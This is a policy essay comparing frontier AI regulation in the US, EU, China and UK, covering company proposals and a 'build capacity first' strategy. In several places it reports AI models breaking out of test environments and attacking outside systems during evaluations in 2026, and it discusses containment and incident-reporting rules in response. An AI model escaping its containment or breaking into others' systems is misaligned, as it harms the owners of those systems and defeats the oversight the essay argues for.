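Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter approach in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying the most advanced models unless they comply with it. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Under the FRONTIER Act, private assessors would do most of the checking, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a model only if there were an imminent catastrophic risk.

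Ropes & Gray trace the administration's position through a December 2025 executive order, which told federal agencies to challenge state AI rules, and March 2026 recommendations to Congress, which proposed a single national standard. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

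The case for one national standard is reasonable. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions today, but those definitions could diverge, and a developer trains one model for the whole country. A national agency could also use classified information that a state emergency office won't have.

A national standard can reduce regulation if Congress overrides state laws before anything replaces them. The FRONTIER Act's timetable allows 180 days to write the licensing rules, then a year from the first licence. If a federal law cancelled state duties on the day it passed and phased in its own on that timetable, developers could go about a year and a half without either. Congress could avoid this by ending each state duty only when an equivalent federal one takes effect. California's requirement for confidential summaries of risk from internal use should stay until then, since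 few other rules give officials regular information about unreleased models.

### How the binding regimes compare

| Jurisdiction | Must a developer submit to a government test before release? | Can the government stop a release? | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No | Only under other laws, such as export controls | None under Executive Order 14409 |
| European Union | No routine test, but the developer must assess serious risks itself | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
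| China | Yes, for many services open to the public | Yes | The service can't lawfully open |
| United Kingdom | No | No specific power for frontier models | None |

Even the EU relies on companies to carry out the duties set by its AI Act, rather than having a government laboratory approve each model. The Commission investigates if it suspects a failure. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show another way of complying with the Act.

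### What the EU has done with its powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its first requests for information went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of.

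Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle is the Act's research exemption, which some lawyers think covers attacks that happen during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument looks strongest for a model already on sale in Europe, as GPT-5.6 Sol was. A company has to assess what a model it sells might do, and a break-in during a test is highly relevant evidence.

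The Commission can learn a lot even if it loses that argument. The Act lets it fine companies for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its formal requests, as well as for breaking the underlying duties. A voluntary scheme has no equivalent penalty. The AI Office had already found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient, and its next step was a request with legal force.

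The European process is slow, though. OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and more than four months later the Commission had not opened a formal case. By contrast, the US Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 three days after its release. The European procedure gives companies a chance to answer and produces a decision that a court can review, but it would do little against a model that was already helping attackers. A binding regime therefore needs a temporary power that can be used quickly, in addition to the slower permanent one.

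If the research exemption does cover tests like these, the EU should narrow it. Research inside a sealed environment can reasonably stay exempt, but once a model reaches somebody else's computer, the victim is in the same position whether the developer was doing research or running a product.

### China's review before release

China has required reviews of many public AI services since August 2023, when its Interim Measures on generative AI took effect. A company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes most general chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs the process with its local offices. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it.

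A technical standard issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks that the company should check for and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Reviewers sample at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90% of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of sampled questions that it should answer.

China has tested hundreds of AI services before they opened to the public, and its developers have stayed within months of the American frontier while complying. A government can evidently require such tests without halting its industry. But the Chinese standard deals mainly with political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and personal rights, so a model could pass easily and still be excellent at finding software flaws.

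A model can pass the question-bank test even if it gives unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 sampled questions, or 10%. That failure rate may be tolerable when the answers are rude or inaccurate, but not when they are working instructions for making a pathogen.

The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use, which leaves the same gap as the EU's rules. They also do little about model weights that foreigners download and run themselves.

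Opponents of licensing can fairly cite China as an example of what a government might do with a veto over releases. A law could reduce that danger by limiting tests to a list of physical and cyber harms and forbidding officials to consider opinions in a model's output. The United States would need such a limit as much as any other country, given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### Britain's choice

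Britain's AISI is one of the best public testing institutes, but no law guarantees it access to models. *Guardrails for growth*, a report of 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, including the lack of powers to obtain models, require incident reports or stop a deployment. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

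The government has been using stronger language but has not committed to a bill. In September its AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Soon afterwards, at the Labour Party conference, he sounded less open to a bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain.

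John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, said the minister was overstating the position. Training on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit, but the law doesn't forbid training itself. Copyright rules for training in Britain also don't cover a model that a Californian company trains at home and sells to British customers.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles for AI, according to a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). People must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the labs, must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The technology should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also said that Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of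 AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

Burnham wants to pursue these principles through Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, went further on 5 December. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she wanted independent testing of AI models, including open-weight ones, to become an established requirement before release, as it is for aircraft and medicines. She also compared AISI's £80 million a year with the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year.

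The next day Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reports his worry that Britain might legislate and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He also said that having rules and nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026), for the Press Association, adds that he thought it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

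Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, appeared on the same BBC programme as Reynolds and called for a pause in AI training, which would go much further than the tests Reynolds was rejecting.

Reynolds has a point about leverage. British customers are a small share of the market, and companies have delayed products over European rules. In 2024, for example, Meta said it would not offer a new Llama model in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain sets up a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites.

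Britain had passed no law when it lost early access to Mythos 5.1 in September. Its voluntary approach did not protect that access and gave ministers no right to complain. Britain also has at least one company to regulate, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

A British law could start with the requirements least likely to drive companies away. Reporting a break-in is a small burden for a developer, and a company would look strange if it left the country to avoid it. Protection for whistleblowers and a power to demand documents after an incident would also add little to the cost of selling there. A compulsory four-week test would be more likely to drive companies away, particularly if American officials insist on testing first. Britain would do better to seek that test jointly with the EU and other countries, because companies would find it hard to abandon their combined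 market.

Business Quarter reports that Burnham plans to negotiate internationally while keeping the ability to introduce protections before the talks finish, which seems to allow for legislation. If the talks stall, rapid incident reporting is the obvious principle to turn into law first, because he has already said developers must do it.

### What the companies want

The three leading American developers have all published proposals that would eventually make some testing compulsory. They disagree mainly about who decides what happens after a test.

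| Company | Proposal in its own or its leader's words | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Law requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models, once it has the staff | The developer |
| Anthropic | Law requiring outside evaluation, with options for an agency to act on bad or unfinished results | An agency, perhaps only through a court |
| Google DeepMind | Industry-funded standards body, voluntary at first and later a condition of release | Not settled |

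This is very different from the 2023 promises. It also suits large companies, because they can afford evaluators and already have government contacts, and because a national law might replace state laws they like less. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following month but said it would have preferred federal rules.

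Their self-interest doesn't make the proposals wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the details.

Developers that publish weights have been more hostile to binding rules. Meta refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. Also in July, the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Mistral still signed the Code.

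Chinese developers have made voluntary promises alongside their legal duties. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that covered red-team testing. Outsiders can do little to check whether the companies keep these commitments, as was also true of the White House promises of 2023.

Open-weight developers fairly object to rules that assume a company can monitor its users or switch a model off, because they can't do either after publication. A small lab may also be unable to pay for a long evaluation. But testing before release is more important for open-weight models, because developers can't withdraw them if a problem appears later. A sensible law would drop the monitoring duties for these models but still require the test, with public money for labs that can't afford it.

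### Building the powers first

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a middle course in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend generously on the ability to regulate well later. This ability requires strong institutions, flexible legal powers and access to information. The aim is to keep as many options open as possible, because nobody can predict what the technology will do.

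The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
2. Its abilities, benefits and risks, and the best response to them, are deeply uncertain.
3. A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Building a competent institution takes years.

The first three points imply that a government should neither rule out regulation nor fix detailed rules today. The fourth is the reason to start now. A government that waits for clear evidence will have to write rules in a hurry, with no experts to help, and may well write bad ones.

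Winter and Bullock defend a position between leaving AI to the market and imposing strict rules at once. They compare the market approach to putting nuclear weapons on open sale, which nobody would want. They also oppose strict rules now because, they argue, governments have usually predicted technology badly. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping and became mostly obsolete when personal computers arrived.

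Their most radical proposal is that governments should spend almost without limit, because they think even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. For example, a $500 million programme with a 5% chance of preventing $100 billion in harm has an expected benefit of $5 billion, ten times its cost. By that standard, CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is far too low, even if the 5% is several times too high.

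The calculation is much less convincing for legal powers, because an unnecessary power can do more harm than unnecessary spending. The June order against Anthropic relied on the kind of broad, flexible authority that an optionality strategy would provide. Officials could act within days, which was valuable, but they used a nationality rule to address a faulty filter and never published their evidence. Flexible powers need limits from the start, such as written reasons, short expiry dates and review by someone outside the agency.

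Deciding when preparation should end is also a problem. Winter and Bullock would have governments act if it becomes clear that they must address "some intolerable risk to public safety or national security". Companies and officials can argue for a long time about whether a risk is intolerable, and the delay favours whoever wants to do nothing. The companies will also have most of the evidence.

Legislators could reduce later argument by specifying in advance some of the events that trigger a legal duty. For example, a statute could say that if a developer's models break into outside systems twice in a year, the developer must get an independent containment review of its next model before staff may test that model's hacking skills. The duty wouldn't apply to a company that avoids such incidents. Officials would still have to investigate what happened, but they wouldn't first have to win a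 debate about the future of AI.

Winter and Bullock published their essay on 20 April 2026, before that summer's break-ins, which by their own reasoning should change the policy. The break-ins are good evidence for compulsory incident reports and for rules on containing models during tests, since companies with every reason to be careful failed to contain theirs. They are weaker evidence for licensing every frontier release, because they happened during tests and caused limited damage.

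Winter and Bullock also suggest that people who want much stricter laws should support the essay's programme because, unlike a ban on frontier development, it can pass. They are probably right about reporting and testing capacity, which any stricter regime would also need. But they observe that early regulatory choices tend to last. A legislature that has just passed a light law may consider the subject closed for years, so the first law should set a date by which the legislature must vote on the next one.
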